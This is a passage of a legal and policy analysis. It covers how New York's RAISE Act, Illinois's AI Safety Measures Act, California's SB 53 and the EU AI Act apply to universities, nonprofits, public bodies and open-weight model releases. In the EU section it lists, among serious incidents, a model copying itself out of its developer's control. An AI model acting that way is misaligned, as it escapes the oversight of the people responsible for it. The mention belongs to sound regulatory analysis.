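Field found nine universities or engineering schools among the Alliance's members, including New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth and Yale Engineering. The Verge asked them whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment before publication. Membership is poor evidence that a university agreed with the advertisements, and Field acknowledged that the universities might have been part of the campaign "inadvertently".

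The universities also had little reason to fear the bill's direct effects, since it already exempted them for academic research. Any loss would have come through the companies whose open models they used. At least one academic objected publicly on broader grounds. Miller, in *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, asked the state to support collaboration between universities and industry and to protect open-source research.

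The sponsors mostly answered by pointing to companies. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared an AI model without a safety plan to a car without seatbelts. In *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025), published in July, he and Bores cited the OpenAI chief executive's own warnings about biological threats. Their most direct reply came in August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), they argued that this agreement showed the "absurdity" of the case against the bill.

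That was a good reply to large companies that called such duties unworkable, and IBM, a leading member of the Alliance, had itself signed the code. It was a weaker reply about open models, because Meta, another member and then a major publisher of open weights, had refused to sign. It did not address nonprofits and universities, because it cited none of them.

Hochul's rewrite removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the part of the bill that most threatened open-weight developers. It kept the compute threshold that the Alliance had called obsolete. Field also reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, but both versions set it at 72 hours. It isn't clear how much the campaign influenced the rewrite. The Alliance spent little, and a much richer political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was running advertisements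 against Bores at the same time.

### Preparations for January 2027

The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it. By September the office had hired its first full-time employee, and Governor Hochul was considering further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November the office opened a website where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and was still hiring staff for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

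The state has also given universities a role in overseeing the companies. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) describes a new centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers from across the state will use Empire AI's computers to test advanced models. Testing a company's model does not make a university a frontier developer, so the researchers would not need the exemption for this work.

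As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have issued any rules on the questions that matter most to noncommercial developers, such as what counts as academic research or whether gifts count as revenue. It could answer them, since the act lets it adopt any rules needed to carry out the law. But it probably could not extend the exemption to Stanford or Ai2, because a rule cannot override the statute's text.

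The office may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, which the act doesn't limit to large frontier developers. For example, it could ask a small nonprofit for more information after an incident, but the penalties for failing to report would still apply only to large developers. Extending those penalties to other developers would take new legislation, which the office can recommend in the yearly reports it must produce from January 2028.

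## Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act and developers run by governments

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law has the same two tiers as California's and New York's, but from 2028 it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It has no exemption for universities, but its duties apply only to a "person", which it defines in a way that probably leaves out universities and institutes run by governments. If Northwestern University, which is private, trained a frontier model, it would need an audit, but the University of Illinois, which is public, would probably have no duties if it trained the same model.

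### Yearly audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers don't need a safety framework until a year later. Their first audit is due in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. No other state requires such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York had audit requirements in earlier drafts of their laws but dropped them.

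The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor does not test whether the model is safe, but must have technical experts in model safety and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's law.

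Some of these rules fit universities and open-weight developers awkwardly. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the Act doesn't define the term. A university whose endowment holds shares in a consulting company might therefore be unable to hire that company as its auditor. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is "deployed", plus five years. A company can end deployment by switching its model off, but if a university has published its model's weights, other people will still have copies after it takes down the download page. A cautious university would therefore keep the report indefinitely.

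The timing also matters for a nonprofit with one very large gift, like the one in the earlier example that received $600 million in 2027 and little before or after. If gifts count as revenue, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must hire an auditor once the 90 days end on 31 March. By 2029 it is back in the lower tier and needs no further audit. The Act doesn't specify whether the nonprofit would still have to publish an audit report that arrived after it returned to the lower tier.

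Illinois, like New York, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs, but it requires them to renew the statement every year instead of every two years. Much of the statement concerns who owns the developer. A nonprofit or private university has no owners to list, so it would mostly supply addresses and contacts.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pritzker signed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Its comparison with New York uses the $100 million compute cost and 100-person harm threshold from the text that New York has since replaced.

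### Sharing a model for research

In Illinois, California and New York, sharing a model primarily for developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment, so it requires no transparency report. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. The version that the state Senate passed has the same wording.

Suppose Northwestern gave its model's weights to ten laboratories studying how the model stores facts. In California or New York, it would have to argue that this work counted as development or evaluation. In Illinois, the work is plainly research on the model, so Northwestern would not have to publish a transparency report or the risk assessment summaries that large developers must include in one. It would still need a framework and an audit, and would have to report critical safety incidents, because those duties don't depend on deployment.

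The exception covers research on the model itself. If a laboratory wanted the weights mainly to design proteins, a strict reader could therefore treat giving it the model as deployment.

Publishing weights openly is harder to fit into the exception, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely matches an open-weight release. A university could argue that its primary purpose was to help other scientists, even if anyone could download the files. But if stating a scientific purpose were enough to avoid the definition, most academic releases would fall outside it.

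The licence would probably matter too. Apertus and Olmo 3 both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so their developers would struggle to show that they released the models primarily for research. A research-only licence would help, but a developer would have the strongest case if it released the weights only to approved applicants who agreed not to pass them on.

Weights shared under controlled access can still leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Llama was far below the compute threshold, but the same could happen to a frontier model. The developer could argue that it had shared the model only for research, and the person who leaked it would not be a frontier developer because they had not trained a model. The weights could therefore become public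 without anyone having to publish a transparency report.

### The definition of "person"

All three states define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. Illinois's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, trusts, companies and corporations, among others, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The New York State Senate used almost the same list in the amended RAISE Act.

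The word "other" suggests that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, so both laws would leave out state universities, government laboratories and foreign state institutes. This is the most natural reading, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

The best argument against it is that many public universities are legally corporations. Illinois law makes the trustees of the University of Illinois "a body corporate and politic", and the state's general interpretation statute allows "person" to include such bodies. However, courts normally prefer a law's own definition to a general one, and the word "nongovernmental" would have very little effect if "corporation" included public corporations.

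California's SB 53 is more open to dispute because its chapter on AI developers, which AGORA reproduces, uses "person" without defining it. A court would have to decide what the legislature meant.

### How California courts treat public bodies

The leading decision is the California Supreme Court's *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006). Students and parents sued several online charter schools, the schools' operators, and the public school districts that had authorised them. They alleged that the schools used attendance forms to claim state funding while providing hardly any teaching. One of their claims relied on the California False Claims Act, which allows lawsuits against a "person" who defrauds the state.

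The court first looked at the wording and history of the False Claims Act, and both favoured the school districts. The act defined "person" with a list of words that usually describe private organisations, and it named public bodies separately elsewhere. An early draft had expressly included public bodies, but legislators removed them.

The court then considered a traditional rule that a statute's general words do not cover government bodies unless it expressly includes them. Later cases added an exception: general words can cover a government body if this would not interfere with its sovereign powers. The court treated the rule and the exception as aids to interpretation that cannot override better evidence of what the legislature intended. It also found that the exception would not apply here, because paying up to three times the state's losses could damage a district's finances for years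 and harm its students. It concluded that school districts were not "persons", but that the charter schools and their operators were.

Justice Corrigan (2024), in *Stone v. Alameda Health System*, applied the same method to a hospital authority that a county had created. Two employees had sued it over missed meal and rest breaks. The Labor Code's definition of "person" also lists organisations that are typically private, and the court held unanimously that the meal and rest break rules did not cover public employers.

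Under these decisions, a California court looks first at the wording, structure and history of the particular law, and uses the rule about sovereign powers only if doubt remains. The result for SB 53 is still unsettled, because it lacks the kind of list that was so important in both cases.

Other parts of SB 53 give mixed evidence on whether it covers government developers. The law mentions "governmental entities" separately when it lists whom the Department of Technology should consult, and it has a clause on contracts between a federal body and a frontier developer. Both suggest that legislators saw governments and developers as distinct. But SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a model from a public university could cause the same harm as one from a company. SB 1047 included the word "nongovernmental" in its definition of "person", and SB 53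 doesn't. This omission is weak evidence that SB 53 covers governments, since SB 1047 was a separate bill.

### The University of California

The California legislature has only limited control over the University of California, which is unusual for a public body. Article IX of the state constitution makes the university a public trust and gives the corporation that runs it, the Regents, "full powers of organization and government".

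This independence has sometimes led courts to treat the university like a private one. In *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Wright (1976) wrote for a unanimous court that the state's limits on interest rates applied to the university. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents* (1980), the California Supreme Court explained that the university, unlike other state agencies, was autonomous enough to be subject to the interest-rate laws for private persons and universities. The court also recognised that general public-welfare rules for private persons can apply to the university, and a duty to report dangerous AI incidents looks like such a rule.

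Courts have reached the opposite result under California's Unfair Competition Law, which might let the state enforce SB 53's basic duties against a small nonprofit. In *PETA v. Cal. Milk etc. Bd.* (2005), an animal-rights group used that law to sue a state milk board over advertisements claiming that California's cows were happy. The California Court of Appeal held that the board was not a "person" under the law. It relied on a 2000 decision that reached the same conclusion about the University of California, even when the university was running a commercial enterprise. A suit against the university under this law would therefore almost certainly fail.

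It is unsettled whether the university is a "person" under SB 53 itself. The basic duties probably apply, because the law has no list of private organisations and a seven-item report hardly interferes with the state's powers. The university takes in roughly $50 billion a year, so it would also be a large frontier developer. It is less clear whether it could be fined, because California law generally protects public bodies from damages meant mainly to punish, and in *Wells* the court was reluctant to assume that legislators wanted to take large sums from public education without saying so expressly.

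SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, whose definition of "person" did not cover the public employer in *Stone*, so a safety researcher at the university might lack the new protections. But California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, expressly covers the university's employees.

### State universities and national laboratories

The University of Illinois would have a strong case that neither its own state's law nor New York's applies to it. In California, it could also rely on sovereign immunity, which limits lawsuits against states. Federal courts have generally treated the university as an arm of the state of Illinois, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue one state in another state's courts without its consent. That ruling does not cover a suit by California's attorney general, but only the Supreme Court can hear disputes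 between states. California would probably have to sue there, and it is unlikely to do so over a missing transparency report.

The University of Illinois is far from reaching the compute threshold. DeltaAI, its main AI supercomputer, has roughly 600 chips, which would take about 13 years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed assumed earlier.

Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, has much more computing power. Its Aurora supercomputer has about 64,000 AI chips and could perform 10^26 operations in about 45 days at the same assumed speed. The federal government owns Argonne, but UChicago Argonne LLC, a company set up by the University of Chicago, runs it under contract. The Illinois list includes limited liability companies, so the operator is probably a "person" even though the government owns the laboratory.

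The US Constitution may still protect Argonne. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court confirmed that states can't directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even one run by a private contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. If Argonne trained a frontier model for the Department of Energy, Illinois probably could not require an audit of that work. If the University of Chicago trained its own model on rented Argonne computers, the protection would be much weaker, because the model would belong to a private university pursuing its own research.

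### ETH Zurich and MBZUAI

Under Swiss law, ETH Zurich and EPFL are public institutions of the federal government with their own legal personality, and CSCS is part of ETH Zurich. If a future version of Apertus were trained with more than 10^26 operations, all three of its developers would probably fall outside the Illinois and New York definitions. Public AI, which offers the model abroad, is private but did not train it, so the two laws might cover no one involved. The EU's AI Act expressly includes public authorities among the providers it regulates.

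California might treat ETH Zurich as a "person". Traditionally, general words like "person" in a California statute don't cover the state's own government, but there is less reason to apply that rule to a foreign university. The US Supreme Court has accepted that a foreign government can be a "person" under some American laws. In 1978, for example, it allowed India to sue drug companies under federal antitrust law.

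California would then have to overcome foreign sovereign immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments and their "agencies or instrumentalities" from most civil lawsuits in American state and federal courts. Agencies or instrumentalities include legally separate organisations that carry out public functions for a foreign state, and ETH Zurich very likely qualifies as one.

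The main exception to foreign governments' immunity from suit is for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government acts commercially when it does what a private party in a market could do, such as issuing bonds. State attorneys general must also meet this test. Missouri sued China over its handling of COVID-19, and in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment to proceed.

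It is unclear whether giving away a model is commercial. California could argue that companies also publish open weights, that a licence is an ordinary private contract, and that the Swiss team distributes Apertus through Hugging Face, an American company. ETH Zurich could reply that it sells nothing and that universities normally publish their research. California's case would be much stronger if American customers paid for access.

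MBZUAI, which Abu Dhabi's government founded, could make similar arguments. The 1976 immunity law also covers organs of a foreign state's political subdivisions, which include emirates such as Abu Dhabi. But MBZUAI has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. If an American company owned by MBZUAI trained a frontier model there, that company would be a "person" in all three states. It would not be immune, because the 1976 law excludes companies that are citizens of an American state.

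### Consortia with public and private members

Public and private organisations often train models together, and the legal structure of their collaboration could decide whether a law covers it. A law could usually cover a separate company or nonprofit more easily than a loose partnership.

*Wells* suggests how a court might treat a separate organisation. The charter schools were part of the public school system, but private organisations ran them, and the court counted both the schools and their operators as "persons". The California Law Revision Commission has discussed such schools alongside other quasi-public bodies that are hard to classify as public or private. A nonprofit company like the one behind BharatGen resembles a charter-school operator, even though public institutions founded it. By contrast, the hospital authority in *Stone* was a separate public agency that the county had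 set up under a state law authorising it to do so.

New York's legislature seems to have expected its law to cover some mixed organisations. It exempted the Empire AI consortium by name, which would have been unnecessary if having public universities as members already excluded it. Illinois's act has no similar exemption.

The definition of "person" also affects the revenue test, because an affiliate has to be a "person" in Illinois and New York. If Northwestern controlled a nonprofit that trained a frontier model, Northwestern's revenue would count toward the $500 million threshold. If the University of Illinois controlled the same nonprofit, the university's revenue probably would not count, because the university is not a "person". The nonprofit would then be in the lower tier and need no audit unless it had enough revenue from other sources.

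When partners don't form a separate organisation, much depends on how the law counts their compute. Suppose a private nonprofit performs 4 × 10^25 operations and a state university performs 8 × 10^25 on the same model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The model is a frontier model in all three states. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the "person" itself has used or intends to use, and the nonprofit's own share is below 10^26.

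If both partners were private, New York could count them as a "group of persons acting in concert" and add their compute together. If one partner is a state university, only the nonprofit is clearly a "person", so the two might not legally form a group. SB 53 has no wording about groups, but California could argue that the partners had formed a joint venture.

Illinois's definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without requiring that person to have supplied all of the computing power. The nonprofit could therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in New York for the same share of the same training run.

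## The EU AI Act: research exclusion, open-source exemption and systemic-risk threshold

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and it expressly covers models from public authorities. A university that publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence will usually have two main duties, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the university has the same duties as Google or OpenAI. But the Act applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unsettled whether a free academic release meets that condition.

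### Which models and developers the Act covers

If a university trains a model and posts the weights online for anyone to download, the relevant rules apply only if the model is general-purpose. As a guide, the European Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. A model that only forecasts the weather or transcribes speech is outside these rules even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, so many large scientific models at universities are not covered. A language model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

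The university must also be a "provider". According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, this means any individual, company or public authority that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under its own name, even if the model is free. A state university therefore can't avoid the Act by arguing that it is part of a government, though that argument would probably work under the Illinois and New York laws.

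Developers based outside the EU, such as ETH Zurich, MBZUAI and Ai2, are also providers under the Act if they place a model on the EU market. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider.

When several institutions build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium as the provider instead. Hugging Face, a company, coordinated BigScience, so it could be the provider of BLOOM even though researchers at many universities helped build the model. The obvious candidate for BharatGen's provider is the not-for-profit company that the Indian universities set up.

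### Exclusions for research

The Act barely regulates research on unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception. A university can train and study a model of any size without duties under the Act, as long as it doesn't release the model or use it for other purposes. Both exclusions end on release. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, confirms that a developer must comply once it places a former research model on the market.

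A university can also bring a model under the Act by using it internally. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. A university that used its own general-purpose model to screen applicants would fit that description, even if nobody outside the university could download the model.

Article 2(6) permanently excludes models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (as reproduced by ETO AGORA). The word "sole" is a problem for most public releases. A university that gives a model's weights to ten laboratories studying how models store facts plainly has research as its only purpose, but it adds another if it also announces that businesses can build products with the model.

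The phrase "put into service" is another difficulty because the Act defines it only for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots. On a literal reading, model weights alone could never meet the condition. A court would probably read the phrase more loosely, since Article 2(6) expressly mentions models and that mention would otherwise have no effect.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* gives the reason for these exclusions, which is that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Recital 109 is more generous than the articles. It describes the duties of model providers as leaving out people who develop or use models for scientific research, and it merely encourages them to comply voluntarily. It doesn't require research to be the sole purpose.

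Some developers may have relied on that broader idea. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face's website, says that models developed for research have a full or partial exemption. Relying on that summary would be risky for a university planning a public release. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can't justify departing from a law's actual provisions, and no article of the Act exempts a model just because researchers made it.

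### When a free release is a commercial activity

A model that doesn't qualify for the research exclusion is still covered only if its developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The Act doesn't define that phrase, which comes from EU product law. The EU's general regulation on product checks uses the phrase in an almost identical definition (European Union, 2024). The Commission refers developers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, for help with interpretation.

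The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A nonprofit's activity can count as commercial, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the nonprofit's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count.

On the narrower reading of the AI Act, most free academic releases fall outside it. The definition already covers supply "free of charge", so the condition about commercial activity must exclude something other than free supply in general, and a university sharing its research is the natural candidate. Other recent EU laws treat software this way. The 2024 Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and under its recitals nonprofits' releases of such software normally qualify. The Commission's view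 that research models from academic groups and nonprofits were "unrepresentative" of models the Act should cover also lends this reading slight support.

On the broader reading, publishing weights for general use counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include uploading a model for public download, with no exception for universities. Legislators also considered open-source releases and treated models differently from finished systems. Article 2(12) excludes most open-source AI systems from the Act, but open-source models get only the partial exemption in Article 53.

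The open-source exemption would be useful even if the Act covered only companies, because they also publish free models, often to attract customers to their paid services. The exemption therefore doesn't prove that academic releases are commercial.

The broader reading seems more likely to succeed against a university that regularly releases models, allows commercial use and promotes them to businesses. The narrower reading is stronger for a single model that a laboratory posts with a paper. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, a cautious university will assume that a widely advertised release is covered.

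A company's later use of the model could complicate the narrower reading. Suppose a university outside the EU releases a model noncommercially, and a company then builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission considers a model first supplied outside the EU to be on the EU market once a product containing it is on that market. It treats the original developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the company becomes the provider. The company's sale probably could not make the university's release commercial, but the guidelines don't address that case.

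### What the open-source exemption removes

If the university is a provider, its duties depend on the licence and on training compute. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
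- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using an official template

Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence. For these models, Article 54(6) also exempts developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The table assumes that the developer is a provider based outside the EU.

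| Duty | Open licence, up to 10^25 FLOP | Research-only licence, up to 10^25 FLOP | Any licence, above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies using the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
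| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The last column applies unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, in which case the last column applies to it too.

The Commission's reason for keeping two duties is that publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on. A developer could release a model under an open licence without disclosing whether it had trained on pirated books. For a fully open developer such as Ai2, which already publishes its training data, the training-data summary should take little extra work.

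EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Research organisations have a separate right to copy works for scientific research, which rightsholders can't override. A university could therefore argue that it may train on websites that have opted out. That argument is reasonable for a private experiment but much weaker if the university plans to release the model for commercial use.

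Under Recital 106, the copyright duty also applies to models placed on the EU market after being trained elsewhere, so a Swiss university that releases a model in the EU can't rely only on Switzerland's research exception.

### Licences that lose the exemption

The licence must let people access, use, change and redistribute the model freely. The Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including a limit to noncommercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular uses. A developer may still require credit, or add proportionate terms to prevent seriously dangerous uses.

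A research-only licence helps a university argue that the Act doesn't apply at all, because it is evidence of a purely scientific purpose and a noncommercial context. If that argument fails, though, the same licence disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. A university that restricts its model to researchers to limit misuse could therefore end up with more paperwork than one that lets anybody use its model for anything.

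A developer that releases weights only to approved researchers would probably lose the EU's open-source exemption, because the Commission requires that anyone interested can get the model. Developers may check users' identities for security, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country. In Illinois, by contrast, limiting release to approved researchers gives a developer its best chance of avoiding the transparency report.

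Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as charging:

- A university can't offer the model free to academics and charge companies for it.
- It can't make the model available only on its own website if visitors have to pay or see paid advertisements.
- It can't require users to buy support or training.
- It can't make access depend on collecting personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it.

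The last rule could apply to a laboratory that asks for names and affiliations before a download so that it can report usage to its funders. Developers may offer optional paid services, so a university could sell consulting to companies that use its model, provided that the model works without the consulting.

TII's Falcon 180B shows how a noncommercial developer can lose the exemption. Its licence lets most users run the model for free but requires separate permission from TII to offer it as a hosted service. This restriction looks like one of the disqualifying terms. If TII supplied the model commercially, it would need both sets of documentation and an EU representative.

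TII still has some time, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission doesn't expect them to retrain these older models, or to recover information about training data if that would be disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in that information.

### How the makers of Apertus complied

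The Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, a month after the rules for new models began to apply. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they designed it to comply with the Act's data provisions and to suit both commercial and noncommercial use. The two remaining duties for open-source models concern data, so the team concentrated on the part of the Act that mattered most to it.

To respect copyright, the team used only openly available data and excluded websites that had opted out of collection. Many sites specify which pages automated programs may collect in a file called robots.txt. The team checked these files as they stood in early 2025 and removed opted-out sites from older collections too, even if the site had allowed copying at the time. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

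The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text by using the Goldfish objective, which leaves a small share of tokens out of the prediction error. The model never learns to predict those tokens in a given passage, so it is less likely to reproduce the passage word for word. Filters removed personal details such as email addresses before training.

Along with the model, the team published a summary of the training content and a document on the EU's Code of Practice. It also gave contact addresses for copyright and personal data requests. It advised users to check regularly for a filter that would apply deletion requests to the model's output, though such a filter works only if users install it.

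Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence meets the conditions for the open-source exemption, so its Swiss developers don't need a representative in the EU or the two sets of documentation. They publish much of the same information anyway.

The Apertus team would have had difficulty arguing that the model was outside the Act. The licence permits commercial use, the team plans regular updates, and the telecom company Swisscom, a partner in the project, offers the model to business customers. This suggests a business-related context, even though the universities give the weights away. The team prepared for the Act, so it did not have to test that argument.

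### Crossing 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the open-source exemption no longer applies above that threshold. Under the American revenue tier, by contrast, a small nonprofit has only the basic duties, however large its model is.

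The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Large training runs need planning, so the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

Suppose the Swiss team plans a dense successor to Apertus with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the team intended to release the model, the two-week notification period could start as soon as it had settled the design and CSCS had granted the computing time. A university that planned to keep such a model for private research would not have to notify anyone, because the research exclusions would still apply.

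The current Apertus model could also cross the threshold through further training. The Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the compute adds up across versions. Apertus 1.5 is at about three quarters of the threshold. By the formula, nearly 6 trillion more training tokens would put it over the threshold, even if spread across several small updates.

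Developers below the threshold therefore have to keep tracking their training compute. If a developer crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk, impose a fine and apply the duties from the date of crossing.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. K2-Horizon's largest model has a high parameter count for its compute, but the Commission would need evidence that it was comparable to the leading models overall to designate it. Six months after a designation, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

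### Contesting the classification

A developer that crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. A noncommercial developer's best argument would be that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It would need to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training hadn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the model's design and data.

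The hypothetical successor to Apertus would have a good case. Its compute would exceed the threshold by only 20% and would be about one fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and that the standard for counting as one of the most advanced models will rise as the field advances. A university model that would have met that standard in 2023 could therefore fall far short of it in 2027.

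A developer can't avoid classification as a systemic-risk model provider by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests, because the Commission treats such safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

A developer that contests the classification must still meet the duties from the moment the model crosses the threshold until the Commission accepts its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a university might have to complete a full risk assessment for a model that turns out not to need one, or delay the release until the Commission decides.

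If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the extra duties end, and an open-source model should regain its exemption. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example after further training. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

### Duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

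- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which experts try to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A serious incident can be much smaller than the disasters that the American laws mainly address. A single death qualifies if the model directly or indirectly led to it, as does serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

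These duties last for the model's whole life, which is a problem for developers that rely on temporary grants. People may still be using downloaded weights and reporting incidents long after the research team has moved to other work. The Act doesn't specify when a published model's life ends.

The duty to protect weights is easier to reconcile with an open release, because it matters only until the weights are published. The Code of Practice also exempts a model from its security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. Noncommercial developers would often qualify for this exemption, because the strongest open-weight models come from companies.

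### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover of €500 million or less, the maximum is €15 million, so a nonprofit with an annual income of €5 million could in theory face a fine of three times its income.

A fine of that size would be hard to justify because the Act requires the Commission to consider proportionality and the seriousness and duration of the violation. But Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, sets no lower maximum for small developers. Article 99, which covers other violations, limits small companies' fines to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount.

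The Act doesn't specify whether public funding counts as turnover. In EU law the term usually refers to income from sales. Under that reading, a university funded mainly by its government would face the €15 million maximum fine. If ETH Zurich's whole budget of about 2 billion Swiss francs counted, its maximum fine would be about 60 million francs.

Public universities have no special protection from these fines. For most other violations, each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, but under Article 101 the Commission decides on fines for model providers.

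Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawal would not remove copies already downloaded.

### Signing the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Developers that don't sign have to explain how else they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

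A university with an open-source model below 10^25 FLOP gains little from signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The open-source exemption already removes the documentation duties that the transparency chapter covers, and the safety chapter is for systemic-risk models, though other developers may adopt it voluntarily. Only the copyright chapter is directly useful, with commitments that include respecting robots.txt, avoiding known piracy sites and providing a contact for complaints. The Apertus team did much of this anyway.

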